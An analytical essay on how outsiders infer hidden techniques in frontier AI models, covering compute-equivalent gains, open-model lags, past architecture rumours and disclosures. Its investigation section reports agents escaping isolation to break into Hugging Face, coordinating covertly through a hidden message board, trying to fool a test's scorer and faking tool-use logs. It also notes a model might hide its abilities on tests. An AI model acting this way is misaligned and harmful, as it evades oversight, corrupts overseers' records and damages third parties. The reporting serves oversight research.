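Converting scores into compute turns ordinary differences in score into large multiples, so a 41-fold gap does not by itself show a hidden breakthrough. A factor of 41 corresponds to 0.789 × log₁₀ 41 ≈ 1.27 in log-odds, the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. Even a prompt that raised a model's score from 50% to 60% would look like a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. Testers ran many of the models under the same conditions, but developers reported some of the scores themselves. Since a harness can move a fixed model's score by tens of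 points, differences in testing could account for some of the gap.

Most of the models in the sample also have public weights, so anyone can inspect their architecture. About 770 models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data are variants of 211 base models, and the team gave each variant the token count of its base. Two variants of the same base and size therefore have the same compute figure and normally the same architecture. If one scores higher, the cause is probably further training, better data for that training, or chance.

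Companies can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The formula counts the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one, so it overstates how efficiently the small model was trained. This may explain some of the most striking progress in the data, which occurred among small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period, and with small developers included it fell about 8,000-fold.

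The regression does not include test-time compute. The team left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no figures for the compute they use while answering. When the team added them back, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although scale remained the largest factor. The unreleased mathematical systems all reason at length, and some use many agents, so they are among the models this regression handles worst.

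### Compute-equivalent gain

Converting an improvement into training compute is an older idea. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare tools, prompts, agent software and fine-tuning. Suppose a model trained with compute C performs better after one of these enhancements. If an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to perform as well, then

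compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One of their cases is LATS, a harness that explores a tree of possible solutions, tests them and feeds the results back to the model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train, so LATS helped more than a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option, so answering took about 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times as much compute. Someone in 2023 who saw only the HumanEval score could have mistaken GPT-3.5 with LATS for a new generation of weights.

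The same harness gets a very different figure on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. There the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was worth 15 points, and LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain is

10^(39/15) ≈ 400.

If the two models had been 20 points apart, the estimate would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because it uses only two data points. A gain can also be large because extra training helps little on that test, rather than because the enhancement helps a lot.

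Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But the gains were often narrow. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but none in translation, even though it had a translation tool. The team also found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in newer models.

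Later work applied the measure to changes made before or during training. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separated techniques that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. They warn that their estimates can't account for differences in training data, which developers often keep private. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treated the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so the same technique can have different values in a small experiment and a huge training run.

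### How fast do methods improve?

Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain but could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scales, even using other published results. Improvements also overlapped, with one set of changes giving a combined gain of 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects.

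Much of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. The team compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team extended such trends to the compute available in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and a better balance between weights and training data for another 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so this total is a very long extrapolation.

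| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| The same, after a correction for bias that Whitfill (2025) proposed | 2012–2023 | Roughly 2,200 | 2.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 2012–2023 | Under 100 | Under 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | Early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 | About 3.4 |

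These rates aren't strictly comparable, since they are based on different tests and starting points. The range still matters when judging whether an unreleased model is ahead of the trend, because over five years a rate of 1.5 a year compounds to a factor of about 8, and a rate of 2.5 to about 98. Even at 3.4 a year, shared progress would take about three years to equal the 41-fold spread between models from one company, so a single unusually good model is weak evidence of a new technique.

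Dependence on scale also creates a problem for the regression. Suppose a secret technique doubles efficiency in a small training run but multiplies it by 50 in the largest ones. Only a few laboratories can afford those runs, so much of the technique's benefit would show up in the regression as an effect of scale. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in β over time, but they had too few models to run a similar check on the company effects. An outside team that tried the technique on a small network might also conclude that it hardly worked.

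### How long an advantage lasts

Outsiders can also measure how soon models with public weights match the best closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it found the latest date at which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-samplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the estimated lag was six months.

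Other measurements give lags of a few months to more than a year:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's level, matched by Llama-3-405B | Over a year |
| All models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 matching GPT-5.4, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Furniture-assembly questions, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The GPT-4 figure is from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. That paper also notes that the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, arrived four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The June figure is from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and the last two are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Even when the lag is short, the best open model may not be close to the best closed one. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the June comparison, while Claude Fable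 5 already had 60.

Proprietary models on sale have recently kept their lead over open models for months rather than years, which limits how long any secret technique can have been essential for reaching a given score. An open model that matches the score doesn't show which technique the proprietary model used. The true lag may also be longer, because Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

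We can learn very little from the lag about models that stay inside a laboratory, because it is measured from a closed model's release. Suppose a company has a capability in September, releases it in December and sees an open model match it the following April. The measured lag is four months, but the company had the capability seven months before the open model did. If the company never releases its model, no lag is measured. Epoch AI acknowledges that laboratories don't always release their best models, and its index can only include models with enough public test results. Its data list Google's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no index score.

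## How earlier guesses about secret designs turned out

When a developer has published neither a model's scores nor its training figures, outsiders can't use statistics to study it, so they guess. They were guessing about GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, and enough has come out since then to judge some of the guesses. Others still can't be called right or wrong, because laboratories often never say how a model works. A guess that nobody has confirmed may still be true, and a company's denial is evidence against a guess but not proof that it is false.

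### GPT-4 as a mixture of experts

In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion weights. He attributed the figure to conversations with OpenAI. It spread widely, usually in charts showing GPT-3 as a dot beside a huge circle for GPT-4, until OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "complete bullshit" in January 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March and, citing competition and safety, gave no details of the model's size or architecture in its technical report.

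A better guess came in June. George Hotz, a programmer who runs a small AI company, said in a podcast interview that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion weights each. Soumith Chintala, who helped create the PyTorch software at Meta, replied that he might have heard the same. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed description, with 16 experts of about 111 billion weights each and another 55 billion weights that every token uses. The two accounts disagree about the number of experts but give almost the same total:

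8 × 220 billion = 1,760 billion

16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1,831 billion.

In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said on stage that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion weights. Nvidia's slides used the label "GPT-MoE-1.8T", in which MoE stands for mixture of experts. Nvidia sells OpenAI its chips, so Huang was in a position to know, though he could have taken the number from the earlier reports. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the size or the design. The model very likely used a mixture of experts, but the number of experts remains unsettled.

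Feldman's claim also included a specific number and a plausible inside source, and it was wrong by a factor of more than 50 if the later figure is correct. The agreement between Hotz, Chintala and SemiAnalysis is better evidence, but all three could have heard the claim from the same person, since Chintala remarked that people passed such information around without wanting to say it aloud.

### Q* as tree search

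In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated Altman, Reuters reported that some staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough. Its unnamed sources said Q* could solve math problems at a grade-school level, and that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

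The name became the main clue. In reinforcement learning, Q* stands for the value of acting in the best possible way, and A* is a well-known method of searching for the shortest path. Within days Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that Q* combined reinforcement learning with a search through a tree of reasoning steps, in which another model scores each step. He could also draw on OpenAI's research on scoring individual steps, published that May, and its hiring of Noam Brown, who was known for poker programs that plan ahead by searching.

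Reuters later reported that Q* became a project called Strawberry, which led to the o1 model of September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason in a long chain of thought, where it could detect mistakes and try another approach. A tree-search program would instead keep several unfinished solutions, score them and choose which to extend, whereas o1 writes a single text and may change approach partway through.

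DeepSeek published more evidence in January 2025 with its R1 model. It obtained similar reasoning through reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and listed tree search and step scoring among the methods it had tried without success. Mark Chen, who helped lead research at OpenAI, responded that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

Lambert was therefore right about reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that o1 uses tree search. Q* may still have used it in 2023, because the project could have changed a great deal in ten months and OpenAI never described the original.

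### o3 as a search system

The same idea returned in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on the first version of its grid puzzles. The model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. In the announcement, Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought with the help of an evaluator model, perhaps somewhat as the program AlphaZero searches through possible moves in chess and Go. He said clearly that this was speculation.

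His clue was the enormous amount of computation, but ARC Prize's own figures suggest a simpler explanation. On 100 tasks, the cheaper run used six samples per task and 33 million tokens in total. The expensive run used 1,024 samples and 5.7 billion tokens. The tokens per sample were

33,000,000 / (100 × 6) = 55,000

5,700,000,000 / (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700.

Each sample was about the same length in both runs, so the extra cost came from running the model more times. A long chain of thought can easily fill 55,000 tokens without any tree search. These figures don't rule out a search within each sample, but they remove the main reason for suspecting one.

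Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, posted on the day of the announcement that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling this up further. He had an interest in crediting the model, but he also knew how it worked. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that the o3 it sold was different from the preview, so outsiders couldn't check his statement on the same model. Chollet's guess about a tree search is probably wrong, but the highest score did depend on more than a single run of the weights, because it took 1,024 samples per task.

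### What OpenMythos contains

Anthropic published no technical paper on the architecture of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the developer Kye Gomez responded with an open-source project that he called a theoretical reconstruction of it. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent-depth transformer* (2026) reports his central proposal, that Mythos is a looped transformer.

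The OpenMythos code divides the network into three parts. A "prelude" of ordinary layers runs once and turns the input into an encoded form, e. A middle block then runs several times with the same weights, and a "coda" runs once to prepare the output. If h_t is the network's internal state after t loops, the next state is

h_{t+1} = A × h_t + B × e + Transformer(h_t, e).

A controls how much of the old state carries over, and B controls how much of the encoded input the network adds again. Adding the input on every loop stops the network from drifting away from the question.

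The value of A matters because a loop repeats whatever it does. Leave out the Transformer term, treat the state as a single number that starts at zero, and let the input add 1 each time. If A is 0.5, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and settles near 2. If A is 2, it goes 1, 3, 7, 15 and passes 65,000 after 16 loops, which would ruin training. Gomez avoids this with a formula from Parcae, a 2026 paper on looped models:

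A = exp(−Δ × exp(a)).

With Δ positive, A always lies between 0 and 1, whatever value of a the network learns.

Gomez added several other published ideas. The middle block contains experts, as gpt-oss-120b does, so the router can choose different ones on each loop. Small adjustments let the shared weights behave slightly differently on each loop, and a learned rule can stop the looping early for easy tokens.

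The project has seven preset configurations, from 1 billion to 1 trillion weights and from 16 to 64 loops. The largest three can accept up to a million tokens and write up to 128,000. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the same limits for Claude Mythos 5, the later model. These are public product specifications, so anyone could copy them without knowing how Anthropic's network works.

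None of the configurations contains Mythos's weights, which Anthropic hasn't published. A model created from the code still needs training. Gomez includes a script for training a 3-billion-weight version on 30 billion tokens of public web text, but anyone who ran it would get a new small model with no connection to Anthropic. A disclaimer on the OpenMythos download page describes the work as independent, not endorsed by Anthropic, and "based solely on publicly available research and speculation".

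### The clues that supporters cite

The idea was circulating before Gomez published his code. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos vs Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4* (2026) describes a social media post of 12 April that linked Mythos to a ByteDance paper on looped models. The post's main evidence was GraphWalks, a test in which a model receives a long list of connections between points and must identify which points can be reached in a certain number of steps. Mythos scored 80%, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4.

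Wang (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Model to ‘Think’?*, also considers the jump on GraphWalks consistent with looping, while calling the whole idea speculation. The test seems suited to a looped network, because each step starts from the points found in the previous step. But Mythos could instead use its chain of thought to keep track of the points, and more training on long documents could also raise the score.

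Other supporters cite Mythos's abilities. In *Reasoning Depth, Not Model Scale*, gr4ig points to its success in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. But finding a vulnerability usually involves many rounds of reading code and running programs, so the harness and the chain of thought also contribute to this success.

A remark by Anthropic fits the guess better. According to monkfrom.earth, Anthropic warned in the Mythos system card of "substantially stronger" reasoning in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network to produce one token. But more layers, more weights or better training could also strengthen that reasoning, as the debate over Astra's results without written reasoning later showed.

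Gomez also says that Mythos can solve problems with many steps without an explicit chain of thought, and that it reasons very well but recalls facts inconsistently. Looped models might well have this second pattern. Raschka describes a 2025 study of small networks in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged. However, Gomez provides no measurements showing that Mythos has the pattern.

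His claim about reasoning without a chain of thought also fits poorly with Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the model could handle much longer mathematics problems with a chain of thought than without one. Its performance on software engineering also improved with more test-time compute.

### Why matching published research proves so little

Suppose someone gives looping a 10% chance before seeing the GraphWalks result. They think a jump of that size would have an 80% chance of happening if Mythos loops, and a 60% chance if it is an ordinary network with more weights and better training. Seeing the jump should then raise their estimate to only

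(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 13%.

The clue is consistent with looping, but it's nearly as consistent with the alternative.

The research papers Gomez cites add even less evidence. They give good reasons why a laboratory might try looping, which can be factored into the initial 10%, but their results would be the same whether or not Anthropic used the method. One reports that a looped model with 770 million weights performed about as well as an ordinary one with 1.3 billion. Gomez infers that Mythos could be much more efficient than it appears, but only if it loops.

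Running the code has the same limitation. It can show that the formula for A keeps the loops stable, and a trained version might even reason well. These would be useful findings about looped transformers, but not evidence about Mythos.

Each added detail also makes the full reconstruction less likely to be correct. Gomez begins by saying that people suspect Mythos of looping, but later writes that it "almost certainly" has some way to stop looping early. He also calls Parcae's method the most likely kind of solution for Anthropic to have used. Even if looping had a 50% chance and three further details each had a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance that all four were right would be

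0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%.

Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) calls the project a "falsifiable hypothesis". It is falsifiable in principle, because Mythos either loops or doesn't, but Gomez didn't make a prediction that outsiders could check and that would count against his proposal if it failed. He allows any number of loops from 16 to 64 and attributes both strong reasoning and weak recall to the same design. A customer with access to Mythos could measure its reasoning and recall without learning whether it repeats its layers.

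Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the guess in anything it has published about the model. The closest it comes is in the risk report, which argues that if Mythos reasons about something without writing it down, the reasoning has to happen inside its forward passes. That is compatible with an ordinary network and with Gomez's design, which also places the loops inside a single forward pass. In a footnote to the comparison of mathematics with and without a chain of thought, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect intellectual property. The missing content could be a detail of the architecture, but it could just as easily be the measurements. In June, *Behold Mythos!* still listed the architecture as undisclosed.

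### What the better guesses had in common

The report that GPT-6 Astra uses looping is a useful comparison because it concerns the same technique but came from reporters. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) promotes an interview about the story with Stephanie Palazzolo, one of the reporters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded by stating a limit on Astra's depth rather than denying the report.

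Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) paraphrases Pachocki and several colleagues as saying OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped design. Taken literally, that would be an admission that Astra loops, but the paraphrase may be stronger than what they wrote, since Pachocki's published post mentions only depth. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that there is no official confirmation.

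| Guess | Main clue | What became known later | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 has 100 trillion weights | One executive's conversations with OpenAI | Altman denied it, and later figures were near 1.8 trillion | Wrong |
| GPT-4 is a mixture of experts | Detailed figures from several people | Nvidia used a matching figure and label | Very likely right, but not confirmed by OpenAI |
| Q* uses tree search | The name, OpenAI's research and its hiring | OpenAI described o1 as using a learned chain of thought | Unsupported for o1, unknown for Q* |
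| o3 uses tree search | High computation per puzzle | An OpenAI researcher described an ordinary language model trained further | Probably wrong |
| Claude Mythos is looped | Test scores and published research | Nothing decisive | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra is looped | Reporting by The Information | OpenAI staff discussed its depth | Likely, but unconfirmed |

The best-supported guesses came from people who claimed to know something about the particular model. The weaker ones came from people who started with a name, a score or a cost and looked for a technique that might explain it. Feldman's mistake shows that a claim to inside knowledge doesn't make a guess reliable. SemiAnalysis gave many numbers that could have been wrong, and Huang's later figure agreed with its total.

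Within about six weeks of the first posts, news stories, newsletters and a company blog had mentioned Mythos's supposed looping. None of those discussed here cites anyone who had seen the design. They draw on the same test scores, the same papers and one another, so the number of articles adds little support for the original guess.

Six famous cases can't provide a reliable success rate for such guesses, because people remember the ones that were striking or later came true and forget many dull ones. The guessers also rarely gave probabilities, so there's no fair way to compare a cautious "perhaps" from Chollet with a confident number from Hotz.

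### Why secrecy favours stories of a breakthrough

When a company keeps a design secret, it also withholds the evidence that could disprove guesses about it. People can therefore go on attributing a model's abilities to a hidden invention for years. If the company denies it, they can reply that it would deny it even if it were true.

However, secrecy is weak evidence of an invention. Hotz argued that secretive companies are usually hiding something less impressive than people imagine. SemiAnalysis similarly argued that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design closed because others could copy it. A company has good reason to hide a sensible combination of known methods if it spent a lot of money finding out which ones work.

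flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* criticises the description of Astra's looping as secret. Raschka traces the basic idea to a 2018 paper, which makes it eight years old rather than ten. He calls it "a tiny architectural tweak" and thinks better training and data explain most of Astra's success. A September 2026 study he describes compared looped and ordinary networks that used similar computation per token and similar memory. It estimated that looping reduced the training compute needed for a given result by 6.8% to 18%. An 18% saving is equivalent to having about 1.22 times as much compute (1/0.82), which is worthwhile but far too little to explain a leap in ability by itself.

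flyingpenguin compares the episode to Edgar Allan Poe's essay on a chess-playing machine that concealed a human operator. Readers admired Poe's powers of deduction, but earlier books had already explained the trick. The comparison gives some support to people like Gomez, since the answer to a company's secret may well be in print. But Poe could also watch the machine play, with its cabinet doors and the timing of its moves, to judge which explanation fitted. Anyone who guesses at a network's layers from its test scores has much less to go on.

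Companies benefit from the idea of hidden advances as well. Willison quotes a passage about Anthropic's "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train an equally good model with less computing power. According to the passage, these improvements stack and give the company an advantage that rivals would struggle to replicate. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without a list of the improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that published techniques don't always stack this way.

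Outsiders also get attention from these stories. A project named after Mythos will attract more readers than one that only offers code for a looped transformer, even if the code is identical. In an article that also introduces a paper he co-wrote, Wang suggests that the Mythos rumours may have increased interest in looped transformers generally. He clearly labels the rumour as a rumour, and introducing his own paper there doesn't make his technical explanation wrong. Still, researchers, journalists and companies can all gain from an exciting guess long before anyone knows whether it is true.

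Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies regularly report externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. If Anthropic did this for Mythos, a very low figure for its depth could rule out the more extreme versions of Gomez's design, such as the 64-loop version. A high figure wouldn't prove him right unless an inspector also confirmed that the network uses the same weights more than once.

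## Disclosures, audits, leaks and legal duties

Kye Gomez reconstructed Claude Mythos from public research, without seeing the real design. Anthropic's staff can see it, and AI companies sometimes show unpublished documents to outside reviewers or let investigators into their offices. Most of what these staff, reviewers and investigators publish is about risk, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or might act against its developer's wishes. They mention design only when it affects the risk, so readers have to pick out the details about design.

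### What a system card covers

A system card reports how a developer tested a model and what risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was the first the company published for a model it didn't put on general sale. The card is more than 240 pages long, but its section on training is short. That section describes the data (web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models), how Anthropic cleaned the data, and the further training that turned the network into an assistant. It doesn't give the number of layers, weights or loops.

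The card is clearer about which version of the model Anthropic tested. Anthropic saved several snapshots during training and also made a version without safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final snapshot with safeguards, so readers know that most of the scores belong to one set of weights. The card also has an appendix on the test harness for SWE-bench Multimodal, a coding test that includes images. This helps readers interpret the score, but it doesn't tell them what software Anthropic's staff use with the model in their own work.

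Mythos improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, and Anthropic had to consider whether this was because AI was speeding up its own research. It determined that other factors were responsible, so it has at least a partial explanation for the jump. Its summary doesn't name these factors, which could include more training compute, better data or a change in architecture.

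Some of the missing details may be in text that Anthropic has removed. In its risk report on the same model, Anthropic says it redacted passages that could help people misuse the model or would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". An internal team whose job is to challenge the report's arguments can see the full text.

Outside reviewers can sometimes see such text too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on this private evidence, but readers still can't see the evidence itself.

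The public first learned of Mythos through a leak. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give early access to organisations that could improve their defences. Staff had been using an early version for 30 days by then, and Anthropic published the system card 12 days later. The leak was good evidence that a powerful unreleased model existed, but a draft written for the public is unlikely to contain more about a model's design than the finished announcement.

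### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two unreleased models without giving them product names. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely, even among its own staff. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the improvement is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

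Model 2's lead looks quite different on two measures. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, it leads by only 1.5 points, which Zvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

Zvi suspects that Anthropic made Model 2 for internal work and deliberately left out some general skills, which would explain both results. However, the older Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5 on the researcher test, by 4.5 points, so gaps of several points can appear between models that Anthropic considers broadly similar. A model that suited the test's harness could also score well on the test without improving much on the index. To check this, Anthropic would have to run all three models through a second harness.

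Anthropic's comments to Axios suggest that the difference lies in training. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. A company can therefore have ordinary reasons for holding a better model than it sells. The gap is also much smaller than the unnamed sources described when they said that unreleased models were far more capable than public ones. But the risk report covers events only up to 15 July, and those sources may have meant other models.

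The report also contains some indirect evidence about architecture. Anthropic argues that its models, including Model 2, are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Zvi lists their weakness at reasoning they don't write down as part of the evidence for this. If Anthropic had greatly increased the reasoning inside the network, its models should have done better on tests of this ability. This counts against the more extreme versions of the looping theory, though a network with only a few loops might still do badly. Zvi also points out that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and hide what it can do.

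Model 2 may affect Anthropic's products even if no customer ever uses it. Axios reports that staff use it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. If Anthropic trains later models on that data, their weights could pick up some of Model 2's abilities, including ones that depended on an internal harness when the data was generated. A customer who tested a later model could not tell that some of its training data came from an unreleased model.

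### What investigators learned at OpenAI

The most detailed outside account of how a laboratory runs its agents came from an investigation of a security failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

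OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents had different budgets, and many ran for several days. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even a context window of a million tokens couldn't hold a transcript that long, so the harness probably used compaction or something similar.

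The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, an average of 58 per agent. The agents that OpenAI set to work together on Navier–Stokes averaged roughly 270 each.

The agents wrote most of their messages in heavily abbreviated English. They also developed mailboxes, rules for who could change shared files, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. One agent sent its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. So a multi-agent system can develop without anyone designing it, and a description of OpenAI's harness would have left out the part that connected the agents.

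The message board also gave the agents a kind of memory outside both the weights and the official harness. When a sandbox reset, an agent's own memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board.

Some of the ability to cooperate was probably in the weights. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers. If so, another company that copied the message board but used a model without this training might benefit much less from the board.

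Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, though they caution that they can't tell how hard these milestones were without further experiments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to spoil their own attempts but gave the others useful information. By the end of the study period, the group still hadn't achieved its main aim of finding a general way to fool the test's scoring system.

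The incident doesn't provide the comparison that was missing for Navier–Stokes. Most of the agents never found the board and worked alone, but comparing them with those that found it wouldn't give a fair measure of what communication added. The agents that found it were usually the ones that OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks, so the two groups differed before any agent sent a message.

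### What OpenAI kept out of the report

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as internal-only and comparable in scale to Sol. "Scale" could mean the number of weights or the amount of training compute, but either meaning suggests that OpenAI didn't need a much larger model to get greater persistence. The difference could come from how OpenAI trained the model, how the company ran it, or both.

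OpenAI removed some context on these two points from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property. It also removed figures for the agents' budgets and the lengths of the transcripts, and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. It had the investigators replace part of one agent's name with "[big]", presumably because the agent had named itself after the size of its budget. OpenAI apparently considers the amount of test-time compute it gives an agent a trade secret.

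The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they were investigating what the agents did and why, and details unimportant to that could still be very important for working out where the model's abilities came from. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

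The investigators couldn't test the research model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could ask for more data and often got it. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the text because there was so much of it, and they warn that these agents made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded tool use, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Anyone who audits a system's design from its logs would have to check that agents hadn't altered the logs.

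### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with the right access could measure things that METR's team couldn't, though the promises themselves aren't evidence about any model's design.

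To test the dependence claim, evaluators would need permission to make all four measurements, scoring the unreleased and released models each with and without the laboratory's full system. Suppose the system added 12 points to the unreleased model's score and 15 to the released model's. The evaluators could publish those two numbers without describing the system, and the public would learn that the unreleased model depended on it less, at least on that test.

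Evaluators would also need access to the servers' records, which could show how many attempts the company made, how many agents it used, and whether the network ran the same layers more than once. Reading the company's safety documents or interviewing its staff wouldn't be enough, because the evaluators would still depend on the company's description.

The value of such an arrangement also depends on who controls the findings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR team's report except the basic scope and terms. If embedded evaluators work under the same rule, the public may know that they found out whether a model depends on more than its weights, but not be told the answer.

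### The Claude Code exposure

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code on 31 March 2026. The company normally distributes the program in a compressed, hard-to-read form, but one release also contained a source map, a debugging file from which anyone could recover about half a million lines of readable code. Anthropic confirmed the exposure and blamed a packaging mistake.

The code showed that Claude Code uses the same kind of tool loop as Codex. Much of the remaining code handles permissions, memory and the limits of the context window. The program shortens a long history in several stages, using milder methods before it summarises the whole conversation. It keeps longer-term notes in ordinary text files and can give part of a task to a subagent with a separate context.

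The code also included features that Anthropic hadn't yet turned on for customers. This is some of the best evidence for the secrecy claim, because it shows that a lab had harness designs the public lacked. But unfinished code doesn't show whether a feature worked or how much it would have improved a score.

The exposed source code couldn't show how the models work. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's servers, so its source contains neither the weights nor the code that runs the network. Even the complete source wouldn't reveal whether Mythos loops its layers or whether the servers make several attempts at an answer. The source is also for a customer product, and Anthropic may use different software for internal research.

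Outsiders can use the code to test how much each part of the harness helps a released Claude model. They would run the model with the recovered harness, remove one part at a time and measure the change in its score.

### What the law requires

European and American laws require developers to disclose different things. The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, requires technical details that mostly go to regulators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses mainly on catastrophic risk.

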